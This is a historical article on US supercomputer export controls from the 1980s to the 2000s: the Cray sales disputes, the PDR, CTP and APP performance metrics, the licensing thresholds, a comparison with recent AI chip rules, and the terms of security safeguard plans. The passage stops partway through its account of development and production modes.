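# Security conditions on US supercomputer exports in the 1980s and early 1990s, and the disputes over Cray sales

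## Why did the United States treat supercomputers as a special export problem?

From the mid-1980s, the United States allowed supercomputer exports to buyers in sensitive countries only if the buyer accepted a security safeguard plan. The plan set conditions on where the computer was located, who could use it and for what, and who could inspect it. Most civilian exports carried no such terms. Supercomputers did because they were rare and expensive, buyers could hardly run them without the maker's help, and a machine that forecast the weather could also help design a nuclear weapon.

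### The machines and their makers

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Supercomputers* (1986), a background paper for Congress, applied the term "supercomputer" to the most powerful class of computers available at any particular time, so a machine could stop qualifying once faster ones appeared. Export regulators needed a fixed threshold. They set one in operations per second, then had to raise it several times as ordinary computers caught up.

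In 1985 most supercomputers were vector processors, and the Cray 1 and the Cyber 205 were the popular models. An ordinary (scalar) computer performed one arithmetic operation per instruction, so it added two lists of a thousand numbers one pair at a time. A vector processor could add a whole stretch of the lists with a single instruction. Its adding circuit worked in stages, like an assembly line, with a new pair of numbers entering the first stage while earlier pairs were still moving through the later ones. Once this "pipeline" was full, results came out in a steady stream. The gain was small for problems in which each step depended on the result of the step before, because the pipeline stayed mostly empty. Simulations of weather, airflow over a wing and the inside of an exploding bomb all suited a vector processor well, because each repeats the same arithmetic at many thousands of points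 in space.

Supercomputers were few and cost roughly $10 million to $20 million each. Cray Research, of Minneapolis, brought out its first machine in the mid-1970s. By the mid-1980s, according to the article *Supercomputers hit their stride*, it had an estimated 70% of sales and about 116 systems installed. The other American supplier was Control Data Corporation, whose spin-off ETA Systems sold the Cyber 205, which had about 40 installations. Three Japanese companies, Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, had just entered the business. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that their machines appeared to be faster than the American ones.

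The American makers also depended on their new Japanese rivals for chips. A committee of the Federal Coordinating Council on Science, Engineering and Technology (FCCSET), which visited the manufacturers every year, reported in January 1987 that Fujitsu was Cray's dominant chip supplier and was likely to become its main foreign competitor. Both American companies claimed that Japanese firms held back their newest components until they had met their own needs, which could leave American customers with parts slower by a factor of two or more. American chip makers did not want to make these chips because supercomputers used too few of them to cover the cost of development.

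Only about 150 American supercomputers were installed, so a single foreign order was worth a long fight to a company, and a government could keep track of the machines. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that controls worked until the mid to late 1980s because the computers were large, few in number and dependent on prolonged vendor support. A buyer who obtained one secretly would have had trouble hiding it and more trouble keeping it running.

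Microprocessors had none of these properties. *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian paper by Goodman, Levin and colleagues from just after the Cold War, describes chips that factories made in volumes of 100,000 or more. Tens or hundreds of them fitted into a suitcase, and owners could replace failed chips without a visit from the maker's engineers. The same paper warns that chips alone did not amount to a supercomputer, because Intel had spent hundreds of man-years on the software for its parallel machines, and without it the hardware was "all but useless". The makers' hold over their customers therefore weakened gradually, and it was still strong in the mid-1980s.

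### Feared uses and ordinary ones

American officials knew what a supercomputer could do for a weapons programme because they ran such programmes themselves. A partial CIA inventory listed 11 Cray 1s in American weapons research. Earlier in the decade, a panel of the Federal Coordinating Council for Science, Engineering and Technology had listed nuclear weapons design first among programmes that would need computers at least 200 times as capable within the decade. The list also included aerospace, weather prediction and fusion research.

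The United States mainly feared that supercomputers would be used to design nuclear weapons, but they had other military and intelligence uses. Missile designers used them to calculate airflow, heating and the behaviour of rocket motors. Code-breakers had to search enormous numbers of possible keys, and the National Security Agency, which broke codes for the United States, had its own Supercomputing Research Center. Submarine hunters had to combine the signals from many underwater microphones to pick out the faint sound of a hull from the noise of the sea. Johnston writes that high-performance computers also helped the United States produce stealth aircraft, airborne lasers and infrared trackers for incoming missiles.

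Supercomputers had at least as many civilian uses as military ones. Companies designed aircraft, cars, drugs and microelectronics on them, weather services ran forecasts, and oil companies turned seismic echoes into maps of the rock below ground. Much of this work used the same mathematics as weapons research, so a buyer could truthfully declare a civilian purpose and still own a machine that could also do weapons work. An inspector who looked only at the hardware could not tell how it was being used, so the American conditions also covered the people who used the machine and the programs they ran.

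A country can build an atomic bomb without a supercomputer. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for members of Congress, note that the designers of the first atomic weapons had only slide rules. A convincing simulation of a nuclear explosion needs computer codes and data that come partly from real tests, and the few countries that have such data guard them closely. A faster computer can help those countries run fewer tests or none, hide their progress from outsiders, and make warheads smaller and more efficient, so that one missile can carry several.

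McLoughlin and Fergusson were writing long after the Cray disputes, but the point about test data applied equally in 1985. A country new to nuclear weapons design could use a Cray to speed up its calculations, but would have no easy way to check them against reality. This counts against the crudest fear, that a country could acquire a bomb just by buying a Cray. A country that had already tested a nuclear device stood to gain more, and India had exploded one in 1974.

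### The law, and the departments that shared it

Two layers of control applied. The international one was COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales to the Soviet bloc and China. COCOM kept common lists of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and any member could veto another's sale. According to Goodman and colleagues, COCOM assumed that Soviet agencies would try to divert Western technology, and it relied very little on Soviet cooperation.

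Physics Today (1989) described an earlier scheme to smuggle augmented Tektronix 4125 computer equipment into a Soviet bloc country. American officials broke it up, apparently after a tip, and stranded some of the goods in a Vienna warehouse, but most had already got through. The Pentagon said at the time that, with the right software, the equipment could be used to design nuclear weapons.

COCOM's embargo did not cover India, Israel or Brazil, so for sales to those countries Washington relied on its own law, the Export Administration Act. The act allowed the government to require a licence for dual-use goods on grounds of national security or foreign policy. The Export Control Act of 1949 had already given the president wide freedom to go beyond the COCOM lists. But American law did not bind Fujitsu or NEC, and a buyer refused by Washington might order from them instead. The United States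 therefore made the 1984 arrangement with Japan.

*Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique of the system, describes how the American government divided responsibility for export controls among many agencies. The Commerce Department had primary jurisdiction over dual-use exports, the State Department over arms shipments, and the Pentagon over military technologies. The Energy Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency dealt with nuclear proliferation, and the National Security Agency dealt with encryption. Supercomputer exports involved nearly all of these areas. According to Johnston, an interagency working group under the Commerce Department handled supercomputer cases in the 1980s through informal guidelines and negotiation with the manufacturers.

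The departments wanted different things. Commerce issued the licences and also had the job of promoting exports. In 1989 its secretary, Robert Mosbacher, defended a relaxation of computer controls, arguing that it would help one of the country's most competitive industries and strengthen the control system by removing restrictions that many scientists and businessmen thought futile. The Defense Department more often resisted loosening the controls, and Johnston cites a study that found the department had delayed, weakened or reversed several attempts to do so. Energy ran the American weapons laboratories, so it knew best what a bomb designer could do with a supercomputer. State had to manage relations with the buyer's government afterwards.

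In 1994 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined dual-use licences from 1985 to 1992 and found that Commerce had not always referred nuclear-related applications to Energy, though the regulations required it.

Refusing a licence also harmed security, because the armed services and the weapons laboratories needed a healthy American supercomputer industry, and every lost sale left Cray with less money for its next machine. The early-1980s FCCSET panel had insisted that defence programmes must not come to depend on foreign vendors. This harm is easy to overstate, because most American supercomputer exports went to Western Europe and Japan, according to White House press secretary Fitzwater (1991). Few people feared a secret nuclear weapons programme there.

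### From Soviet leakage to nuclear proliferation

At the end of the 1980s, the worry shifted to nuclear proliferation. On 31 October 1989, nine days before the Berlin Wall opened, Senator John Glenn of Ohio, a leading advocate of tight controls, gave a Senate speech titled "Supercomputers and Superbombs". In the central passage, which Johnston quotes, Glenn warned against complacency. The world had seen no new nuclear test explosions, he said, but proliferation could also take "a more insidious route", in which a country acquired an arsenal without exploding a device or even assembling one. According to the *Congressional Record*'s index for that year, he also put into the Record that day a *New York Times* article by John Markoff and Stephen Engelberg, "U.S. Debates Selling Supercomputers to 3 Nations".

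The following spring, an opinion article in The Washington Post (1990) made the case more bluntly, arguing that Third World governments with missiles and atomic bombs were fast replacing the Soviets as the greatest threat to American cities. It accused a small group of Bush administration officials of trying to export supercomputers to Brazil, Israel and India, in a reversal of the Reagan administration's policy.

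Glenn was right that monitoring for test explosions would miss a country that never tested. He probably overstated what supercomputers could do, because, as McLoughlin and Fergusson explain, a bomb simulated without test data remains partly a guess. But a government might still accept a simple weapon it had never tested, and nobody in Washington could rule that out. Glenn's argument required only that a supercomputer be useful for making a bomb, not that it be sufficient.

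The new concern about proliferation changed what safeguards had to prevent. When the concern was the Soviet Union, the danger was that a third party would steal the machine or buy it from a careless owner, and an honest buyer could help prevent this. With proliferation, the suspect was often the buyer's own government. A weapons scientist could use the computer without moving it, either by logging in with a password or by having a colleague run a program. Most of these governments were not enemies, and flatly refusing India or Israel did diplomatic harm that refusing Moscow did not. A sale with conditions therefore appealed to officials who could neither fully trust the buyer nor easily turn it away.

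After the 1991 Gulf War, the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programmes made the danger of proliferation much more vivid. In June 1991, after American and Japanese officials finished a round of talks on supercomputer exports, Fitzwater said both governments were particularly concerned about the development of nuclear weapons and missiles. The Soviet collapse added to the concern for a less obvious reason. Goodman and colleagues observe that nobody had doubted the Soviet state's ability to control sensitive technology, only its willingness. After the collapse, the willingness seemed to have grown but the ability had shrunk, so Western governments worried that such technology might pass through Russia to countries such as Iraq and Iran.

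### Main events, 1984 to January 1996

Most of these dates come from Johnston. Mflops are millions of floating-point (decimal-number) operations per second, and Mtops, a later measure, are millions of theoretical operations per second.

- **1984:** The United States and Japan negotiated a safeguard arrangement for supercomputer exports to other countries.
- **1988:** The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act included a definition of a supercomputer for export licensing, with a threshold of 160 Mflops.
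- **31 October 1989:** Senator Glenn gave his warning about proliferation without testing.
- **1990:** The Commerce Department replaced the single threshold with three, for different groups of countries. The Bush administration launched the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, under which an exporter had to apply for a licence if Commerce gave notice that a product might serve a weapons programme.
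- **May 1991:** COCOM members agreed to free dual-use goods that were widely available outside their own countries.
- **6 June 1991:** The United States and Japan concluded new consultations on supercomputer controls.
- **1993:** Cray's attempt to sell a supercomputer to India collapsed after years of licence review.
- **September 1993:** The Clinton administration announced that it would raise the supercomputer threshold from 195 to 2,000 Mtops.
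- **February 1994:** After lobbying by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the administration lowered the new figure to 1,500 Mtops.
- **March 1994:** COCOM came to an end.
- **6 October 1995:** President Clinton announced a system that sorted countries into four tiers and ended controls on computer sales to close allies.
- **December 1995:** American officials said that they had successfully concluded talks with Japan on the change.
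- **January 1996:** The Commerce Department export bureau published the rule that put the new policy into effect, with the fullest public list of safeguard conditions.

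## How did regulators define and measure a supercomputer?

For most of the 1980s, the US government had no published definition of a supercomputer. Under the 1984 arrangement with Japan, officials kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines by name and applied the same controls to any new model that exceeded 100 Mflops. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments, reports that manufacturers came to see the government's informal, sale-by-sale decisions as arbitrary.

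Ordinary computers came in far more models than supercomputers, so regulators could not control them with a list of names. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed a licence. The Commerce Department first exempted some personal computers, such as the IBM PC-XT, in January 1985. For computers that still needed a licence, licensing officers relied on a calculated figure called the processing data rate (PDR). Its faults explain much about the measure that replaced it.

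### Processing data rate

The processing data rate (PDR) measured how many millions of bits a processor could work through in a second. Vivian Lawrence of the National Institute of Standards and Technology set out the calculation and its problems for the Commerce export bureau in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (1989). Lawrence explains that the definitions had accumulated over 15 to 20 years. The calculation for a single processor ran as follows:

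1. Take an instruction to add or multiply, and count the bits in the instruction itself. The regulations called for the shortest instruction that could directly address the whole of main memory.
2. Count the bits in the operand, meaning the number that the instruction works on. Here too the regulations called for the shortest format available, with a minimum of 16 bits for fixed-point (roughly, whole-number) arithmetic and 30 bits for floating-point.
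3. Combine the two counts in a weighted sum and divide it by the execution time. This was the manufacturer's published time for the fastest suitable instruction, on the assumption that the instruction and its data were already in the fastest storage.
4. Do this for fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic, and keep the higher result.

A processor that could neither add nor multiply had a PDR of zero.

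If a machine had several processors that shared a main memory, its total PDR was the PDR of the highest-rated processor plus 0.75 times the PDR of each of the others. If the processors did not share memory, each counted as a separate computer.

Lawrence used the limits then in force for China to show what could go wrong. An exporter could meet either of two pairs of limits: up to 155 Mbit per second and up to 72 Mbit of memory, or up to 100 Mbit per second and up to 134.5 Mbit of memory. She compared two machines built from the same processor, rated at 88 Mbit per second.

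One machine had sixteen of these processors, linked in a network called a hypercube, and each had 8 Mbit of its own memory. Since the processors shared no memory, regulators counted each one separately, at 88 Mbit per second. Their combined memory was only 128 Mbit. The machine met the second pair of limits, so a licence was possible.

The other machine had two processors sharing 80 Mbit of memory. Its total rate was 88 + 0.75 × 88 = 154 Mbit per second, just under the ceiling of 155, but that ceiling applied only to machines with 72 Mbit of memory or less. The other pair of limits allowed enough memory but capped the rate at 100 Mbit per second. The machine met neither pair of limits, so it could not be licensed.

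China could therefore have bought the machine with eight times as many processors and more memory, but not the smaller one. The regulations did include a figure that would have shown the difference, the "cumulative total" of all the rates in a transaction, which was 16 × 88 = 1,408 Mbit per second for the hypercube. But not every licensing decision took it into account. Commerce had already revised the China limits by the time Lawrence published, though the definitions used in the example had not changed.

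The score also counted the bits in the instruction, so a machine with long instructions could outscore another that did the same arithmetic at the same speed. The preference for short operands was a poor fit for scientific work, which often needed long ones, and Cray's machines used 64-bit words. Lawrence found that the definition of execution time made no sense for one common parallel design, in which a control unit broadcasts each instruction to many small processors.

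Officials also disagreed about the PDR of particular machines. The Defense Department drafted a handbook with six worked examples to settle such disputes, but Lawrence found inconsistencies in it. In one example with pipelined arithmetic, a new sequence of operations had to wait until the last set of registers had been read. Lawrence thought it could start sooner, which would cut the execution time by 25% and so raise the same machine's PDR by a third. She concluded that the definitions were inadequate for computers already in common use.

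### The first published thresholds

The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 required the Commerce Department to publish a definition of a supercomputer. In December of that year, Commerce proposed a threshold of 160 Mflops, the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1. Johnston writes that the act itself contained this figure, but the Stanford study he cites for it attributes it to Commerce's proposal.

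In January 1990 Commerce published a revised proposal with three thresholds, at 100, 150 and 300 Mflops. Each corresponded to a different level of safeguards, depending mainly on the country of destination. Manufacturers had complained that the 1988 figure was too low, so Commerce also promised to review the definition every year. Johnston writes that the three thresholds took effect, but Goodman and colleagues call them a proposal and report that the final definition had to wait for other events, including new talks with Japan. Goodman's account is more detailed and probably correct.

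Mflops had the advantage of being familiar. Engineers could calculate a machine's peak from its clock speed and the number of floating-point results it produced per cycle, and manufacturers already advertised the figure. But a count of floating-point operations doesn't measure code-breaking performance, which relies heavily on logical operations, and it treats a 32-bit result the same as a 64-bit one. It was also of little use for rating small computers, which COCOM still controlled.

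### Composite theoretical performance

In June 1990 COCOM adopted a new measure to cover all of these cases, composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in Mtops. A year later the United States and Japan agreed to define a supercomputer as any machine of 195 Mtops or more, and stopped listing machines by name. Commerce published the formula and the definition in February 1992.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule that revised the instructions for calculating CTP, gives the full method. The calculation starts from the "computing element", typically one arithmetic unit inside a processor, and has three steps.

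For a floating-point unit, the rate R is 1/t, where t is the time in microseconds for one operation. For a pipelined unit, t is the length of one clock cycle. A simple logic unit, or a unit that handles only fixed-point numbers, gets a third of this rate, R = 1/(3t).

The theoretical performance of the unit is TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + WL/96 adjusts for the word length, WL, in bits. A 64-bit operation counts in full (L = 1), a 32-bit operation counts for two-thirds, and a 16-bit operation counts for half.

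**Combination.** The ratings of all units that can work at the same time are added together, fastest first:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

For units that share memory, each coefficient C is 0.75, the same fraction as in PDR. For units without shared memory, C starts at 0.75 and falls in stages to 0.30 for units beyond the 256th. It is reduced further if the links between units are slow.

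The third step removed the anomaly in Lawrence's example. With fast links, her sixteen-processor hypercube would now rate 12.25 times as high as a single processor (1 + 15 × 0.75). Her two-processor machine would rate 1.75 times as high.

A one-processor Cray X-MP shows how the formula worked on a real supercomputer. Datapro's *Cray Research Supercomputers* (1987), a trade reference guide, gives the X-MP/14 a word length of 64 bits and a cycle time of 8.5 nanoseconds, or 0.0085 microseconds. Its floating-point adder therefore has a rate of 1/0.0085 = 117.6 million operations per second. The word-length factor is 1, so its TP is also 117.6 Mtops. The rule treats a processor that adds and multiplies in the same cycle as two computing elements, which brings in the multiplier at the same rate:

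CTP = 117.6 + 0.75 × 117.6 = 205.9 Mtops

This is a minimum, because the X-MP also had separate units for reciprocals, integer addition and logical operations. If all three could run alongside the others, they would add 0.75 × (117.6 + 39.2 + 39.2) = 147 Mtops, for a total of about 353. Both results exceed the 195 Mtops threshold.

A slightly slower clock makes the answer less certain. Datapro's *Cray Research Supercomputers* (1986), an edition from eight months earlier, lists the one-processor X-MP models with a cycle of 9.5 nanoseconds. At that speed, the adder and multiplier give 184 Mtops, and all five units give 316. The machine is below the 1991 threshold if only the adder and multiplier count, and well above it if all five units do. An exporter had to understand the design in detail to know which units could run simultaneously, but under the rule, officials would assume that units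 could do so if the manufacturer claimed it in a manual or brochure.

### Bell's objection, and the case for one number

While the two governments were preparing for their 1991 talks, Gordon Bell attacked the new measure, CTP, in *If you like pointless exercises*. Bell was chief scientist of Stardent Computer, which sold powerful graphics workstations, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome. He called CTP "a bureaucrat's delight" and argued that no machine could ever deliver the performance it implied, because a "theoretical operation" had no physical meaning. He said the measure mixed logical, integer and floating-point rates with word lengths, data rates and some arbitrary constants. Since the result bore no relation to performance on any program, he argued, it would rate real computers too high or too low at random.

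Bell also complained that fast logical operations on 16-bit data could earn a machine the same rating as 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. This was possible, but the 1994 version of the formula discounts such operations. For a unit limited to simple 16-bit logic, it counts only a third of the operating rate and gives half the word-length credit of a 64-bit unit. The logic unit would therefore have to run six times as fast as a 64-bit floating-point unit to earn the same rating.

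Bell's practical worry was where the threshold would fall. The bureau was concerned with computers between 200 and 1,500 Mtops, and he pointed out that workstations and microprocessors were close to the bottom of that range. He expected the measure to draw more companies into licensing. He also thought a determined buyer could get around it by buying boxes of parts rated at 50 to 100 Mflops each, all below the limit.

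Bell was less critical of PDR. He thought it acceptable for anyone who insisted on a single number, since it was close to the manufacturer's peak speed and a test could verify it. He wanted to require that the machine reach its PDR on a test program. His view is hard to reconcile with Lawrence's account of PDR, in which the bits of the instruction counted and the shortest operands set the score. Bell described PDR as a measure of 64-bit arithmetic, which suggests he had in mind something closer to peak Mflops.

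He suggested that the bureau instead use one or two well-known benchmarks, such as Linpack or the Livermore Kernels, which are standard programs that engineers run on different machines to compare their speed. The bureau would choose them according to the use it feared, whether weapons calculations, real-time control or code-breaking. Suppliers could then propose a threshold that changed over time.

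The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), written as CTP was being phased out, gives the clearest official argument for a single calculated number. According to the guide, a rating system for export control has to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit, and able to produce one number for each computer. Benchmark results depend heavily on software, and the guide notes that better compilers and tuning can sometimes double an application's performance. An exporter who wanted a low rating could submit a badly tuned result, and the buyer could then tune the software after delivery. A rating based on theoretical peak performance avoids this problem because tuning cannot raise a computer's performance above that peak.

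This answers Bell's complaint that no machine could reach its CTP. Regulators could use a ceiling that no machine reached, but it was a more serious problem if some machines fell much further short of it than others, because the ranking would then be wrong, and licensing depended on the ranking. In its 1998 report *Export Controls*, the General Accounting Office (GAO) accepted that Mtops indicated raw speed but not how a given machine would perform on a given application. Goodman and colleagues found that CTP also hardly measured communication between computers, on which many military systems mainly depended.

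### Raising the threshold

The 195 Mtops threshold soon became outdated. By 1993, Johnston reports, American workstation makers had products that exceeded it, although nobody had thought of them as supercomputer companies. The American Electronics Association complained that a customer could turn a mid-range workstation into a supercomputer "like a Lego set" by adding a board with faster microprocessors.

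The licensing threshold for ordinary computers was lower still, at 12.5 Mtops, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). That was about the power of a PC with a 33-megahertz Intel 486 chip, which a hobbyist could buy for roughly $1,000. A computer therefore legally counted as a supercomputer at about 16 times the power of a good home computer.

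In September 1993 the Clinton administration announced a threshold of 2,000 Mtops, which needed Japan's agreement, but the talks that ended in December produced only 1,500. Commerce put the lower figure into the regulations on 24 February 1994, but the Bureau of Export Administration wrote in its rule that the United States was still seeking agreement on 2,000.

The same rule set lower limits for computers that exporters could ship without an individual licence. The limit was 500 Mtops for eligible countries on a nuclear non-proliferation list and 1,000 Mtops for most other eligible countries. To deal with the Lego problem, the rule barred exporters from using this route for parts they knew would raise a machine to the supercomputer level.

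Each increase in these limits could end safeguards on computers already delivered, as well as free new ones from individual licensing. Once a type of computer no longer needed an individual licence, the exporter and the foreign buyer were no longer bound by the special conditions of the original licence. Restrictions on re-export and the general prohibitions on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work still applied. A one-processor X-MP rated between about 200 and 350 Mtops, below even the stricter limit of 500, so the special conditions of its American licence would have lapsed in 1994 if it was in an eligible country.

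By May 1994, regulators were also applying CTP to individual chips. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulations* (1994), a rule from that month, controlled microprocessors with a CTP of 80 Mtops or more and an arithmetic unit that handled at least 32 bits at a time.

Until then, the governments had settled each new threshold by negotiation. Goodman and colleagues proposed a method for choosing it. They first estimated the level below which controls could not be enforced, because the machines were too small, numerous and widely sold, or because countries of concern could build their own. In mid-1995 they put this level at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops and expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They then looked for military applications that needed more computing power than this. A group of research applications started at about 7,000 Mtops, and a group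 of operational ones, such as battlefield surveillance, at about 10,000. They thought a sensible threshold lay between the lowest enforceable level and the level these applications needed, and they wanted it reviewed at least once a year. On their figures, the 1,500 Mtops threshold then in force was at most about 40% of the lowest enforceable level.

In January 1996, the tier system replaced the single definition with limits that varied by tier. Tier 2 covered countries of low concern, and tier 3 covered those of greater concern, such as China, India and Israel. The Bureau of Export Administration raised the limits in *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) and *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced the largest increase, to 190,000 Mtops.

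| Date | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1991 | About ten named machines, and new models above 100 Mflops | Unpublished practice, shared with Japan |
| December 1988 | 160 Mflops | Commerce proposal |
| January 1990 | 100, 150 and 300 Mflops, by country group | Commerce proposal |
| June 1991 | 195 Mtops | Agreed with Japan; published February 1992 |
| September 1993 | 2,000 Mtops | Announced; Japan agreed to 1,500 |
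| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops | In force |
| January 1996 | 10,000 Mtops (tier 2) and 7,000 (tier 3) | Upper limits for export without an individual licence; the tier 3 figure applied to civilian buyers |
| August 1999 | 20,000 Mtops (tier 2) and 12,300 (tier 3) | As above |
| October 2000 | 45,000 Mtops (tier 2) and 28,000 (tier 3) | Upper limits for export without an individual licence |
| December 2003 | 190,000 Mtops | Control level for most destinations |
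| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New measure |

The early entries define a supercomputer, while the later ones mark the point at which an exporter needed a licence, so they are not strictly comparable. The figure still rose almost a thousandfold between 1991 and 2003.

### The end of CTP

Commerce dropped CTP in April 2006. By then, the metric rated cheap machines as equal to expensive ones. Ordinary microprocessors had gained circuits for sound and video that performed many short-word operations at once, and CTP counted these operations. In the rule that made the change, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) estimated that this overstated the scientific power of such systems by up to a factor of two. CTP also arguably understated the power of vector supercomputers, the machines that mattered most for national security. According to the Bureau's guide, calculating CTP sometimes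 required a manufacturer's confidential design details, and experts could still disagree about the answer.

The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only floating-point additions and multiplications of 64 bits or more. The exporter multiplies each processor's peak rate by 0.9 if it is a vector processor and by 0.3 if it is not, then adds up the results. The unit is the weighted teraflops (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second.

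Two Cray machines in the guide show the effect of the weights. Each processor in the Cray X1E, a vector machine, had a peak of about 18 billion operations per second and a rating of 0.0163 WT, so it took 47 of them to exceed the new threshold of 0.75 WT. Each processor in the Cray XT3 was an ordinary AMD Opteron chip with a peak of 5.2 billion operations per second and a rating of 0.00156 WT, so it took 481. It would have taken about 3,500 one-processor X-MPs to reach the threshold.

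Officials based the weights on the share of peak speed that machines achieved in practice, and used Linpack results to help set them. Bell had proposed using Linpack itself as a threshold 15 years earlier. Commerce still refused to make exporters run benchmarks, but it now relied on benchmark results to correct the formula.

His warning about boxes of small parts also proved correct. Under APP, as under CTP, officials did not add up the performance of computers connected by an ordinary network. The guide gives the example of a cluster of servers, each with four Opteron processors, joined by Ethernet. The cluster rates 0.00624 WT, the figure for one server, no matter how many servers it contains. The Cray XT3 used similar chips, but every processor counted because a special network connected them. By 2006 Chinese clusters of commodity parts were among the world's 500 fastest computers, and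 Commerce cited them as a reason for setting the threshold as high as 0.75 WT.

### Comparison with AI chips

APP is of no use for controlling AI chips. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is, and AI work runs mostly on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The United States therefore needed a different measure when it restricted advanced chips in October 2022 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. A revision in October 2023 set out two measures, total processing performance and performance density.

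Total processing performance is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The 2023 revision applied the strictest controls to chips scoring 4,800 or more. Like PDR, the measure combines speed with the number of bits, but it doesn't count the bits of the instruction. Short operations count for less than they did under CTP. An 8-bit operation counts for an eighth as much as a 64-bit one, compared with five-twelfths under CTP's word-length factor.

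Performance density is the same score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Under the 2023 revision, a chip with a score as low as 1,600 still fell under the strictest controls if its density was at least 5.92. None of the earlier measures took size into account. A buyer who cannot get one powerful chip may order many smaller ones, each below the limit when rated alone. The density test addresses this problem, which Lawrence would have recognised from her hypercube.

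## What did a security safeguard plan require?

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), the rule behind the tier system, contains the fullest published list of conditions for a security safeguard plan. Section 776.10(h) listed 36 conditions, and regulators chose from them case by case. Only some of them appear in documents from the 1980s.

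### From application to licence

The exporter applied to the Commerce export bureau, and other departments then reviewed the application. Under the 1996 rule, an application for a civilian buyer in tier 3 would generally succeed. If the buyer did military or weapons-related work, the reviewers decided case by case. They considered the buyer's activities, its country's involvement in nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes, and its government's relations with other countries of concern. They also considered whether the computer would serve one purpose or several.

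In the 1980s the Supercomputer Interagency Working Group, which Johnston describes, was responsible for this review. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of formerly secret papers on foreign scientists' access to supercomputers inside the United States, mentions a "Supercomputer Working Group", probably the same body. That group drafted policy options for a senior committee under William Schneider, an under secretary of state. The committee's meeting on 12 August 1985 included officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice, the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency, NASA and the National Science Foundation.

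Once the reviewers were ready to approve a sale, the bureau told the exporter which safeguards it wanted. The exporter then had to submit a plan in which the buyer agreed to carry them out. The buyer signed the plan, the export control authority of the buyer's country certified it, and the bureau issued the licence with the safeguards as conditions.

The rule supplied the wording of the foreign government's certificate. A government agency certified that the buyer had declared it would use the computer only for the stated purposes and would keep to the safeguards, but the agency did not vouch for that declaration. It also promised to tell the United States about any evidence of changes, such as a transfer of ownership, that could affect the safeguards. American officials could ask for further assurances about weapons work. If they suspected that the government issuing the certificate itself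 wanted a bomb, the plan needed other checks.

### Delivery, housing and permitted uses

The exporter was responsible for preventing theft in transit. It had to send the computer by attended or monitored shipment over the most secure route possible, and could not use the services or facilities of any tier 4 country (Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria). The buyer had to keep the computer in one secure building, protected at all times against theft and unauthorised entry. The buyer could not re-export the computer, or transfer it within the country, without written permission from the bureau.

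The licence also specified who could use the computer and for what, and changing either needed written permission too. The software sent with the hardware had to support the approved uses. The exporter could not send any technology for developing or producing the computer, so a buyer would not learn how to build another.

### Security personnel and the exporter's representatives

To run the safeguards from day to day, the buyer provided security personnel at the site, and the exporter provided representatives, either on site or readily available, to guide them. Under a separate condition, the bureau could require the exporter to provide staff for a fixed period to help manage, operate and safeguard the computer.

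The security personnel supervised the computer's security around the clock and decided which users were acceptable. They inspected programs when necessary, and could stop one mid-run and examine its output. Every day they read the usage logs, which they had to keep for at least a year. They also looked after the tapes and files that held archived work. If they suspected a breach, they had to report it immediately to their own government and to the exporter's representatives. Only the few people needed to run and maintain the system could go near the computer, the operators' consoles or the sensitive storage areas.

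The exporter's representatives had to be present for some tasks, including opening accounts, assigning passwords, taking random samples of data, generating the daily logs and certifying programs. The security personnel worked for the buyer and might have opened an account for a weapons laboratory if a superior had ordered it. With a Cray employee present, they would have had to deceive the employee or ignore the procedure.

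The buyer had to report suspected violations to the exporter and to its own government, and the exporter had to report any information about possible violations to the bureau. American officials therefore relied heavily on a private company for information about its own customer. Cray could lose a customer if it reported a possible violation, but it could lose the right to export if it concealed one.

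### Accounts and passwords

The exporter's representatives installed the password system, and only they could change it or be trained to change it. The security personnel issued new passwords to individual users often and at unpredictable intervals. They could refuse a password to anyone, and had to refuse one to anybody whose work broke the terms of the licence. A user who misused a password lost access.

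Only the representatives could see or alter the source code of the operating system, the software that controls everything else on the computer. Much of the plan depended on this condition because the operating system kept the logs and enforced the limits on users. A programmer who could rewrite it could run a job and erase the record of it.

Nationals of the seven tier 4 countries were "restricted nationals", who could not enter the facility or use the computer without written permission from the bureau. The centre could not issue them passwords, do work on their behalf or knowingly connect to networks they operated. The ban on working for them covered an authorised user who ran a program as a favour to a restricted colleague. It did not apply to a weapons scientist from the buyer's own country, so the plan relied on the approval of each user and each use to keep such a scientist out.

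The licence could also set a monthly allowance of processor time. The centre needed written authorisation from the bureau for any request that exceeded it. The limit made it harder for a centre to hide a large secret project alongside its ordinary work.

### Development and production modes

Scientists changed their programs too often for security personnel to inspect every version, and approving a program meant little if its author could alter it the next day. The plan therefore required the operating system to treat every job as either development or production.

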